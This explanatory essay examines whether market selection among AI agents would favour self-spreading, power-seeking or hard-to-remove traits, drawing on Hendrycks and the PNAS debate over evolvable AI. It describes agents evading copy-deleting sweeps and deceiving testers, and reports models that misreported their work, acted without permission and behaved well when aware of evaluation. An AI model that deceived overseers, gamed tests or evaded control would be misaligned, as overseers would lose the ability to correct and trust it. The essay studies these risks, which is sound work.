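# Would competitive selection give AI agents goals of their own?

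## What would it mean for an AI agent to acquire a goal of its own?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and stored memory that let it carry out tasks over many steps. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. The instructions set the job, the tools let the agent send messages or change files, and the memory carries facts from one session to the next. As with other products, companies copy and alter the agents that sell and drop the ones that don't. Some writers think this amounts to natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that such selection would favor agents that spread themselves and gather power, whatever their designers wanted.

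The idea dates back to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler proposed that machines evolve through selection for their usefulness to people, as animals and plants evolve through natural selection, and that machines would one day rule the earth.

In one ordinary sense, AI agents already have goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* also describes agents as using tools to achieve specific goals. But people give agents these goals, such as closing the March accounts or booking a flight. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer,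 Feng and colleagues (2026) cataloged 30 widely used agents, including only those that could break a broad objective into parts. They noted that they used words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without implying human-like intentions. Calling a system an agent therefore doesn't settle whether it could acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

### Lewontin's conditions

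Selection works on populations. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith defines a Darwinian population as a collection of particular things that has the capacity to evolve by natural selection (*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, 2009, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). A population of agents is a set of agents that do comparable work and compete for the same places, such as the same clients. For example, a hundred bookkeeping agents serving small firms form a population, which wouldn't include a chess program.

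The standard account of what gives a population this capacity comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in reproductive success). Darwin's example of wolves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells, meets all three. Some wolves have longer legs than others, and long-legged wolves tend to have long-legged pups. Long-legged wolves also catch more prey, so they starve less often and leave more pups. Over generations, long legs spread through the pack and beyond it.

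Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created the same conditions, including variation and heredity, in software. Twenty agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They varied only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it and inherited a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

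The differences in reproductive success came from the payment rules. In one market, every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token the agent wrote (a word or a piece of a word) cost one unit. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, would lose 209 units a round and, with an opening balance of 1,000, go bankrupt in its fifth. By round 25 the average had dropped to 160 tokens, and in eight runs out of ten the whole population descended from a single founder. Accuracy had also fallen, from 37% to 10%, even though correct answers were not penalized, because a model that skips the working gets most of these sums wrong. In a second market, where tokens were free and each wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

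Some of this could have come from the rewording alone, so Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which agents left and prompts were copied at random. Accuracy in the control rose to 67%, but ten runs were too few to distinguish this increase from noise. Final accuracy was significantly higher than the control's in one market and significantly lower in the other.

Lewontin's conditions for selection do not require living things. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and allowed for cultural as well as genetic inheritance. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Software can pass on more than a wolf can. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants, which it calls Darwinian, from the "Lamarckian" case, in which later models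 or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. The name comes from the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire in life. An agent copied with its memory fits the Lamarckian case.

An agent variant's fitness is the expected rate at which people or programs copy it or keep it in use, compared with its rivals. Using the expected rate excludes the effects of luck. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the example of an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten. Its expected number is five, though it will never have five. Similarly, an agent that loses its place because its client's warehouse burned down need not be less fit than a rival that stays in use.

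The phrase "keep in use" is there because software can last without multiplying. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) describes a similar case in biology, a population in which nobody reproduces for a time but one type dies of disease faster than the other, so the proportions of the two types change. Some versions of Lewontin's conditions count this as natural selection and others do not. Godfrey-Smith is mostly inclined to call it only part of the process. Agents routinely last without being copied, for example when a client renews a contract for another year.

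The three conditions together are enough for evolution by natural selection only if nothing cancels them out. Suppose tall individuals have slightly more offspring than short ones, but those offspring tend to be a little shorter than their parents. *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that these two effects can balance, leaving the population unchanged. An agent population could stall in the same way if copying tended to undo the feature that made the original successful.

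### The bookkeeping agents

Suppose vendors rent out bookkeeping agents to small firms. The agents may well share a model, since nearly all the agents Staufer and colleagues cataloged rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). But the agents differ in their configuration, meaning their instructions, their tools and how their memory is organized. When a client renews, the vendor copies that client's configuration, with small changes, for new clients. Configurations disappear when their clients leave.

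One variant stores a client's records in a format that only it reads well. Its books are as accurate as any others, but a firm that wants to switch has to reconstruct years of entries or pay somebody to do it. As a result, many firms sign up again when they would otherwise have left. The designers wanted only accurate books and didn't intend the format to keep clients from leaving.

Some invented numbers show how this could play out. Say that one agent in ten has the odd format, that 95% of its clients renew each year against 80% for the rest, and that vendors hand out new copies in proportion to renewals. A year later the format's share of the market is

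(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.117,

or a little under 12%. That looks like very little. However, the ratio of odd-format agents to ordinary ones grows by the same factor every year (0.95/0.80, about 1.19), and after thirteen years the format has more than half the market. If contracts ran by the month, with the same renewal rates, it would take thirteen months.

Now suppose someone sells a cheap converter in year ten, so clients can leave easily. The format loses its advantage but remains far more common than at the start. This is a reason to prefer the later wording of Lewontin's conditions, which requires that offspring inherit the trait, to the 1970 wording, which requires that they inherit the fitness. Godfrey-Smith uses height as an example. If tall people have more children in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation is taller even if being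 tall no longer helps anyone.

People make all the decisions in this example. Clients decide whether to renew, and vendors decide what to copy. The example still meets Lewontin's conditions because, as usually stated, they don't distinguish between natural and artificial selection. Whether human choice changes which traits spread is a separate question.

### Three meanings of "a goal of its own"

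In the loosest sense of the word, a goal is a stable tendency to bring about the same result, across many clients and in varied circumstances. The variant with the odd format has a goal in this sense, because it tends to keep clients, as anyone could see from the renewal figures. But an agent might also use British spelling for every client because its model learned from a lot of British text. It would be odd to call that a goal of the agent's, or to think that the spelling must be useful.

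People also speak of a thing's function, meaning what it is for. Unlike a mere tendency, a function is something a thing can fail to perform. A smoke alarm with a dead battery has no tendency to warn anyone, but we call it broken because warning people is still its function. In the bookkeeping case, the intended function (what designers, sellers or users mean a thing to do) is to keep accurate books, so the agent has failed if the books come out wrong. Suppose instead that a client finds the records easy to move and leaves. The format has malfunctioned if keeping clients is one of its functions; otherwise, the vendor has lost a customer but nothing in the agent has gone wrong. Philosophers disagree about where functions come from. One answer, selected-effects theory, holds that a trait's function is the effect for which it was selected in the past.

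In the most demanding sense, acquiring a goal means acquiring a represented goal, which is a state inside the agent that stands for an outcome and steers the agent's behavior toward it. For example, someone who means to catch the 8:10 train and finds the road closed will try another road because they have the train in mind. An AI agent's goal could be represented in words, such as a line in its memory reading "make sure this client renews" that it consults when deciding what to do. It could also be represented without words, as a pattern of activity in the model's network that steers its behavior in the same way.

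Renewal figures will not show whether an agent represents the client's staying as something to bring about, but its response to an obstacle might. If the agent's odd record format makes it hard for the client to leave, the vendor could convert all the records to an open format. An agent with that goal would tend to look for another way to keep the client. If it had only a habit of using the odd format, it would go on keeping the books and the client would be free to leave.

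An organism can have a goal in some of these senses but not others. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where the fluke's next host, a grazing animal, eats the ant. This tendency is stable, and most biologists would readily say what the climbing is for, but hardly anyone would say the fluke has a mental picture of a cow. Hendrycks similarly calls AI agents "selfish" when their behavior spreads their information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

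In a subtler case from the arithmetic market, prompts that did well when tokens cost money contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". An agent running on such a prompt does represent an outcome, namely saying little. But the prompt was copied because it saved money, and no agent had any representation of money. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback or memory. So even when selection produces a represented goal, that goal may be something other than survival.

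Our question has two parts, and answering one doesn't answer the other. The first is which traits would spread among agents that compete for clients, and whether these would include the traits that Hendrycks fears. The second is whose purpose a favored trait would serve. A reader could accept every number in the bookkeeping example and still doubt that the agent had gained anything. The vendor collects the fees, and the configuration is what gets copied. The underlying model may be the same one that the vendor's rivals use, and the particular agent working for a client may never be copied. The format's hold on clients may also serve nobody's purpose and be a side effect that happens to bring in money.

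The designers wanted the format to store accurate books, and it does. But it has spread through the market because firms that use it find it hard to leave. Is its purpose now to keep clients?

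## Why would competition favor agents that spread themselves and seek power?

The odd record format took over the bookkeeping market because the invented renewal rates favored it. Hendrycks argues that real competition would favor traits of the same kind, including much more dangerous ones. The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions, so they will evolve by natural selection.
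2. Companies, governments and militaries adopt whichever agents win and hand over more and more control to them, so the designers' intentions have less and less effect on which agents spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
4. The mechanisms that lead animals to help one another would not lead AIs to help people.
5. Therefore, the most influential AI agents will tend to be selfish, at people's expense.

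Hendrycks hedges this in places, writing that evolutionary forces "could" have this effect and that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent it.

"Selfish" here still means spreading one's own information at others' expense, with or without a motive. For example, male lions often kill other males' cubs, because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. By one estimate, this causes a quarter of cub deaths. Lions know nothing about genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon lose out to the genes of more violent lions. Hendrycks likewise says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly.

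### How the winners would change

Hendrycks replaces heredity with a looser condition, "retention", which requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. Copying an agent meets this condition, and so does training a new model from scratch with the data and designs that worked last time. Some evolutionary theorists are loosening the condition too. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to show that a population can evolve by natural selection without its members ever reproducing. So it is fairly safe to say that AI agents can evolve.

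The premise about adoption is a prediction about how people will behave. Suppose a company's agent has produced good advertisements for a year without needing correction. The company stops checking its work, then stops giving detailed instructions, and eventually lets it spend money. Rivals that keep a person in charge of every campaign are slower and pay more, so they either do the same or lose business. Once agents also help develop their successors, people have less say over what the new agents are like, and Hendrycks expects many generations to pass in minutes.

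Hendrycks sees the same trade-off in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions are much harder to explain. Later, large language models turned out to have abilities their developers hadn't anticipated. This history shows that people will give up some understanding for better performance, but not that the programs they chose were better at spreading themselves, except by being better products.

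Being useful helps an agent spread, and Hendrycks lists this trait first. Seeming useful also helps. People reward a model for answers they believe are right, so when a user is mistaken, a model that could give the right answer can do better by agreeing. An agent that is hard to switch off because it is tied into a firm's daily operations is more likely to be there next year than one that is easy to deactivate. An agent with more money and access can often do more for its owner, which gives the owner a reason to keep it, and it may be able to influence other people to adopt it too.

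Weak scruples could help an agent in the same way. An agent that must never get caught breaking the law will usually behave like one that must never break it, but it has an extra option on the rare occasions when it could gain from an undetected crime.

### Why the usual sources of altruism would not help

Animals do help each other, and sometimes give up a great deal to do so. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives serving a queen and never breed. Hendrycks therefore has to explain why selection would not make AIs similarly kind to people.

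One source of such help is reciprocity, in which an animal helps another that is likely to repay it. This works only while the other has something to offer. People cooperate much more with each other than with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks AIs far more capable than people would have as little to gain from us as we do from ravens. Today, though, a bookkeeping agent stays in use because a client pays for it, so a kind of reciprocity still favors serving the client well.

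Another source is kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. The usual condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the argument survives the correction.) Between an agent and a person, r is about zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough. Between two agents with the same configuration, r is close to one. A bookkeeping configuration that made each agent recommend its own copies to other firms could spread even if the recommending cost it some business. Kin selection would thus tend to make AIs favor each other.

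Hendrycks makes a similar point about selection between groups. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops. A group made up only of AIs might outcompete a mixed group if the people in it added nothing.

Hendrycks argues that expecting more intelligent AIs to be more moral requires three assumptions: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that an AI that knew them would act on them. Even an AI that wanted to maximize happiness might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them.

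### Evolvable AI

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026). They call an AI system "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think current trends may soon produce such systems.

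They distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, or domesticated selection, people set the standard of success and control which variants reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. Developers already improve prompts this way, generating many variants and keeping the best. In the "ecosystem" scenario, or feral selection, people don't decide which variants multiply, and those that last longest, take the most resources or get around restrictions become more common. The bookkeeping market is domesticated, since clients and vendors make all the decisions. It would start to become feral if the agents could rent servers and install copies of themselves. The boundary may be hard to locate in practice, and Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

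AI could also evolve faster than animals do, partly by passing on learned improvements, which is known as Lamarckian inheritance. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the PNAS paper cites modules that developers add to a model and methods for merging models, both of which preserve and recombine what earlier systems learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* raises the possibility of "agent-directed" evolution, in which agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements.

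Ready-made components would speed up adaptation further. Bacteria can acquire resistance to an antibiotic by taking up a gene that evolved in a quite different lineage. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could similarly work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that does it. An agent that needed to move its files to another server could use software that programmers have already published, rather than wait for a lucky mutation.

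### Why imperfect control could backfire

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares attempts to control AI copying to antibiotics and pesticides. Unless the control is perfect, it selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from it.

Another example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company sweeps its servers every month for unauthorized copies of an agent, and each sweep deletes 99% of them. One copy in 100,000 has a quirk, perhaps an unusual way of naming its files, that gives it a 50% chance of surviving each sweep. Between sweeps, the survivors multiply until they fill the space again. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of quirky copies to ordinary ones by 50 (0.5/0.01), so after three sweeps the quirky copies are in the majority. A less effective sweep would favor them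 less. If it deleted half the ordinary copies and a quarter of the quirky ones, the ratio would grow by a factor of only 1.5.

Müller and colleagues conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems has to be absolute and complete. But several imperfect checks might be enough if they are combined. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one will rarely resist the others. If one copy in 100,000 can evade the sweep and one in 100,000 can evade a second, independent check, only one in ten billion can evade both. The checks might not be independent, though, because an agent clever enough to understand one might also understand the other.

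This is why it matters what people breed AI for. Farmers have bred cows for milk and wheat for bigger grains, and neither trait helps the cow or the wheat escape human control. If anything, thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to manage. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could also make them better at deceiving people and avoiding control. Domesticated selection could then weaken developers' control over the systems, even when it produces exactly the trait they selected for.

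Breeders may also fail to notice when something goes wrong. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that people will have to judge complex systems by their behavior, and behavioral tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks has only about a 1% chance of turning up in a test of 10,000 tasks, but it would happen about a thousand times over a billion tasks in ordinary use. They add that deception gives a system leverage over people, which it might use to gain the ability to copy itself, turning domesticated selection into feral selection.

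According to The Brighter Side of News, the authors think domesticated selection is less likely to end in catastrophe than the ecosystem scenario, where they describe selfish behavior as the default. They cite digital worlds such as Tierra, in which self-copying programs competed for computer memory and parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

### The step from selection to selfishness

Most of the weight in both arguments rests on the claim that selection favors selfishness. Lewontin's conditions don't imply it. Nor does the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that Darwin's logic applies outside biology. When copying is faithful, the equation says that

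change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z is the trait, w is fitness, and Cov(w, z), their covariance, measures how far the two go together. For the record format, let z be 1 for agents that have it and 0 for the rest. With the starting share and renewal rates used earlier, the covariance is 0.0135 and average fitness is 0.815, so the format's share rises by about 0.017 in the first year, as before. But z could just as well stand for accuracy or politeness. The equation gives the effect of selection on a trait once we know how the trait affects fitness, and it contains nothing that would make the selfish traits the fit ones. In the arithmetic market, likewise, whether competition favored accurate agents depended on the payment rule.

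The word "selfish" can hide this gap. If it describes any behavior that helps an agent spread, then selection favors selfishness almost by definition, and an honest, accurate bookkeeping agent that wins clients is selfish too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses a narrower definition: selfish traits are those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The alarming conclusion depends on this narrower definition, and a trait can easily meet the broad one without meeting it. The argument therefore also needs a claim about the conditions in which agents compete.

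Suppose two agents keep equally good books. Any trait that makes one of them harder to drop will tend to spread, whether it is a strange record format, a habit of flattering the owner or control of the payroll. Such a trait may spread even if it makes the agent's work worse. If the odd format made the books slightly worse, and vendors placed 10% fewer new copies of the agent as a result, the agent's yearly growth factor would fall from 0.95 to 0.855. That is still higher than its rivals' 0.80, so the format would continue to gain share even though clients were getting worse books.

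Nobody in this story has bad aims. The designers wanted accurate books, the vendors copied what sold, and the clients avoided the trouble of switching. The agents don't have to think about survival either. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it alters the behavior of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life simply by thriving. A separate argument, instrumental convergence, holds that an agent with almost any goal has reason to stay in operation and acquire resources. That argument requires an agent that pursues goals, whereas selection could favor the same behavior in agents that had no such reasons. Hendrycks sometimes conflates the two arguments.

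Clients could stop the format from spreading if they noticed what it did and chose another agent. But checking costs money, so firms that check have higher costs than competitors that don't. As agents take over purchasing and software development, there may also be fewer people left to notice. The strongest form of the argument is that selection favors whatever keeps an agent in use, including some things that are bad for people and either hard to see or expensive to refuse.

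This version depends on how much buyers and developers can see and how freely they can choose something else. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree with Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking, but they hold that designers still direct the evolution of AI, much as breeders direct that of cattle.

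## Does it matter that people choose which AIs are copied?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing in a market meet Lewontin's conditions, and that AIs that reproduced on their own and fought over resources for many generations could become a grave danger. But they don't think the danger follows from meeting those conditions. People decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and as long as they do, Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish systems would have an advantage.

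### More and less Darwinian

The argument starts from Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations meeting Lewontin's conditions still differ widely, and can be placed in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. These include how faithfully copying preserves traits, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is. In a smooth landscape, a small change to an organism makes only a small difference to its fitness, so a population can improve step by step, whereas in a rugged one a small change may be ruinous. Paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution score well on every dimension, and marginal cases score poorly on at least one. For example, an empire can outgrow its neighbors without having anything that counts as offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves but never mutate.

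The bookkeeping agents would be a mixed case. Software can be copied almost perfectly, but vendors can borrow a good tool from a rival's agent, so one configuration may descend from a dozen others. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective as lineages mix like this. Vendors can also scrap a design and write a new one, whereas evolution in nature mostly takes small steps.

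That is less reassuring than it sounds. Tangled lineages and sudden redesigns make it harder for selection to build something as intricate as an eye over thousands of generations. But the odd record format is a single feature, and it spread because its clients renewed more often. It would have spread faster if vendors had borrowed it from each other.

The dimension Boudry and Friederich care about most is the part that intelligent agents play. People can direct variation by designing changes they expect to work, and selection by deciding which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more, because whoever chooses the variants determines what kind of AI results, even if the changes are random.

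The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, is a useful test case. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and scores that version on coding tests. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such systems are gradually getting closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests and so still determine which agents have descendants.

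### Two senses of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The minimal sense covers anything that meets Lewontin's conditions, including deliberate breeding, and AI systems clearly undergo selection in this sense. But the evidence that natural selection makes creatures selfish comes from wild animals, such as the lions that kill cubs. Those animals evolved under blind selection, in which nobody chooses which animals reproduce.

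Dogs show why it matters that people do the choosing. Dogs vary in temperament, they pass their temperaments on, and some leave more pups than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do. Yet breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or stop it from breeding, so aggression toward people lowers a dog's fitness.

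In an appendix, Hendrycks writes that Lewontin's conditions move AI risk from speculation to "a question of degree". According to Boudry and Friederich, he also sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection there because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but it greatly affects what selection produces, and the arithmetic market supports them on this point.

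Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been more thoroughly domesticated than cats. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AIs can still be dangerous. Breeders have selected some dogs for viciousness, and an American Bully XL can endanger even its owner. An army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would also have domesticated them. Breeders also don't necessarily act in everyone's interest. Open Forum remarks that tame AIs would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

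Domestication can also be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated plants and animals go feral, notes that many species have done so even though domestication can leave a species less able to thrive in the wild. Boudry finds it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral too, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe.

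Boudry and Friederich add that AIs outside human control might plan their own evolution and so escape blind selection too. In that case, selection would not push them toward selfishness by default. But people would no longer set the standard, so the example of the dogs would not be reassuring either.

### Industries that grew safer

Hendrycks's argument also depends on competition weakening people's control over AIs. Boudry and Friederich respond that two dangerous industries, aviation and nuclear power, became safer while companies competed. Airlines advertise their safety, and a failure can ruin them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious lapses in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. Early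 critics had predicted that rival suppliers would cut corners to build cheap reactors quickly.

Boudry and Friederich attribute such results to customers who want safety, strict regulation and liability laws. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear power. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could go wrong in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large neural network. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason why either difference would give selfish AIs an advantage.

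Another difference, which they don't discuss but which seems more important, is that a plane crash is public and everybody agrees it is a failure. A firm that can't easily leave its bookkeeping agent may never find out why, and in the vendor's accounts it looks like a loyal customer. Competition can make flying safer because passengers and regulators hear about crashes, but it puts no such pressure on a trait that customers can't see.

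### Unconscious selection

Darwin called this "unconscious" selection, in which people favor some animals over others without any plan to change the breed. As Boudry and Friederich recount, *On the Origin of Species* begins with "methodical" selection, in which breeders deliberately produce the animals they want, and uses unconscious selection as a middle case before reaching natural selection. A farmer who keeps the best laying hens and eats the rest only wants eggs, but over enough generations the flock changes.

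The bookkeeping clients select in the same way. They renew because switching is a nuisance, and the record format spreads even though nobody decided to favor it. People control all the copying, so by the biologists' standard the agents are domesticated. Boudry and Friederich expect domesticated AIs to be docile because people will weed out the traits they dislike, but people can do this only with traits they notice.

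How many clients would have to notice? The format's yearly growth factor was 0.95, against 0.80 for ordinary agents. If a share d of the clients who would otherwise have renewed discover the problem each year and leave, the factor becomes

0.95 × (1 − d),

which falls below 0.80 once d is more than about 0.16. So roughly one client in six would have to catch on every year. That could easily happen if a trade magazine ran an article about the format. It is much less likely if firms discover the problem only when they try to leave. The vendor could end the matter at once by changing the format in every copy, but the vendor is making money from it.

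Flattery may be a case of unconscious selection. Boudry says the AI industry is under such strong pressure to make its systems obedient and helpful that they become annoyingly sycophantic. Few users would ask for an assistant that agrees with their mistakes, but users may still prefer agreement when they judge each answer separately.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised a related objection, which Boudry quotes. When anyone can copy and modify a model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that breeding was usually like this. Thousands of people, often with no plan, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. Because their tastes differed, dogs evolved in many directions, and Boudry thinks a variety of buyers would likewise make AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish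 type.

This works for traits that some buyers like and others don't. But an agent that is hard to leave has an advantage whether its clients want speed, thoroughness or a friendly manner. Dogs show this kind of convergence. They range from chihuahuas to Great Danes, yet most tolerate people because nearly every owner needed a dog that did.

Müller and colleagues also pointed out that platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters, even if developers select for docility. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. Boudry argues that the harm is real but comes from people who wanted to make money, and that calling the product "selfish" adds nothing. That seems a fair point about blame, but it doesn't make the addictive product any less likely to outcompete others. In the bookkeeping market, nobody set out to trap the clients.

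So selection in a market of AI agents counts as domestication, though much of it may be unconscious. Rana and Singh propose a checklist for regulators that allows for degrees. It covers whether agents can create new instances on their own, whether changes to prompts, memories or tools persist and pass to later versions, and what produces variation. It also covers what does the selecting, such as market performance or engagement, and how much access agents have to the outside world. The bookkeeping agents have inheritance, variation, selection and some access to their clients' systems, and lack only the ability to copy themselves.

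### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 the dispute reached PNAS, which had published *Evolvable AI*. In a letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called the paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied that breeders can miss rare failures because they judge an AI only by its outward behavior. They added that there is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easy it is to control.

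In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that all breeding worked this way until recently. For thousands of years, people selected dogs by how they looked and behaved, without knowing anything about genetics. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin, who said much the same in 1859: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". They also concede that breeding without this knowledge has risks. Varieties of potato have often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

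The history of dogs shows that people can tame what they don't understand, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. A breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog, which the neighbors soon learn about, while a developer may have a million copies of a misjudged model at work with the same flaw. How often imperfect tests miss such flaws is partly a mathematical question, and there are formal results on it.

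An intelligent AI might also work out what its developers were testing for and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich consider this circular as an argument about selection, since an AI that hides selfish motives must already have them. For selection to explain the motives, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish in each generation without their developers ever responding effectively. However, a bad trait can survive testing even in an AI without motives, because a variant that misbehaves only in situations the test leaves out will score as well as one that never misbehaves. The test neither removes the trait nor favors it, so the trait will spread only if it also brings some advantage, such as making the agent more useful.

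The trade-off between usefulness and control would supply that advantage, but Boudry doubts that the trade-off exists. Developers have selected chess programs for cognitive ability for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program only has to choose moves. People buy an agent to finish jobs without help, which means getting past obstacles, some of which are restrictions that people put there on purpose.

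The two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle to argue that, when society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst that experts think could happen. Boudry objects that the principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution, and for the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID pandemic. But he supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

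### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out the following month, was a partial test of the argument. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

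OpenAI held the model back because it saw a trait it didn't want, which is the kind of selection Boudry and Friederich expect. It did so a day before a conference for software developers, whose business it was trying to win from Anthropic. But Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes this as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for such reasons.

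The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and it showed less of what OpenAI calls "laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and having it persist through difficulties. Müller and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, although one model isn't enough to measure its strength. The case also isn't evidence that the market favors deceptive agents, because GPT-6.1 Astra had never competed for customers. Its deceptiveness must have come from the way OpenAI developed it.

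OpenAI didn't abandon the lineage either. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the company would keep refining the underlying model and that this work could shape later versions of GPT-6. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is like a dog breeder keeping one litter off the market but continuing to breed from the parents.

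A model can also reach the market with a worse trait than its predecessors had. OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, and similar models. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations. OpenAI's own tests may have caught the problem, since a company can know about a flaw and decide that its safeguards are sufficient. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that the model was also remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised concerns that it behaved well to pass.

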